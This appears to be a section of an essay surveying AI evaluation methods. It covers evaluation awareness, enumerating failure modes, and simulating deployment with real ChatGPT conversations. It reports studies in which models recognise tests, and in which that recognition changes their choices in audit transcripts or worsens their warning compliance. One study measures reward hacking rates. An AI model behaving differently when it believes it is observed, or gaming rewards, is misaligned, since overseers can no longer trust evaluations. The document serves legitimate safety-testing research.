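Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which came from real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly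 the level of American models within months.

These scores measure what models can recognize when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether it changes their behavior. The scores also depend on the comparison material, since all the models tended to judge records written by Claude as more like real use.

Anthropic comes closer to measuring an effect by using a model's internal vectors to judge whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, but cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic warns that models may recognize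 tests more often than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

A model can behave worse when it recognizes a test, although testers usually worry that it will behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, mentions of a test appeared in the chain of thought in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

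The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

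Matched prompts partly protect against this, because if both versions look equally artificial, awareness of being tested should affect both similarly and largely cancel out when the results are compared. This fails if the rare version looks more like a test than the common one. A tester can check by mixing both versions with real prompts and asking a model which ones come from a test, as Li and colleagues did. Even a well-matched pair doesn't show how often a failure will occur in real use.

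### How many failures are there to find?

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that a tester cannot list and check every failure mode of a model that people can use for anything, and that no finite set of fixes could cover them all, because new tasks and tools can always produce new kinds of failure.

They think testers can list the failures of a bounded application, such as reviewing contracts from one country. The boundaries include the users, the types of input, the sources the model can search, the rules for a good answer and the period of time. They expect the same failures to recur within these boundaries. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, two error types made up 86.35% of the failures of 14 models.

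If the number of known failure modes grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, then by one estimate, finding five more modes requires observing about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more requires about 220 times as many. Testing would soon reveal the common failures but could take impractically long to find the rare ones.

The practical advice is sound, but the evidence for a short list is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that each application has a limited number of failure modes but don't measure how quickly testers find new ones within a single application. Their categories can also be broad. One of the two HumanEval error types, AssertionError, usually means only that a program gave the wrong result, which can have many causes. A test plan should therefore state the application's boundaries, and the tester should rerun the tests when, for example, the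 product gets a new tool or starts serving users in another language.

### Testing without a mechanism

A tester can also sample real user requests without relying on theory. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the rates with those after release. The models classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as they did conversations in real use.

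When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test reuses prompts that caused trouble before and covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Williams and colleagues had also predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the assumption that rates stay the same, but for GPT-5.4 it didn't overall. Their worst prediction was 1.7 instances of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 responses, while the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service.

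Sampling real conversations can estimate how often users will encounter a failure, which a matched pair can't do. But it can easily miss rare failures, just as a few samples can miss a rare leak of memorized text. Automated search, such as SURF, can find rare failures without a theory, but its failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them.

None of these studies compares mechanism-based tests with sampling or search at equal cost, so there is no good evidence that one approach finds more failures than another for the same money. The approaches also work well together. If a search finds a prompt that makes the model contradict a user who is right, the tester can guess at a cause, such as the form of the question, and build matched prompts to check it. If the guess holds up, the tester can use it to predict which other questions are likely to cause the same failure,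 then sample real conversations to see how often users ask them.
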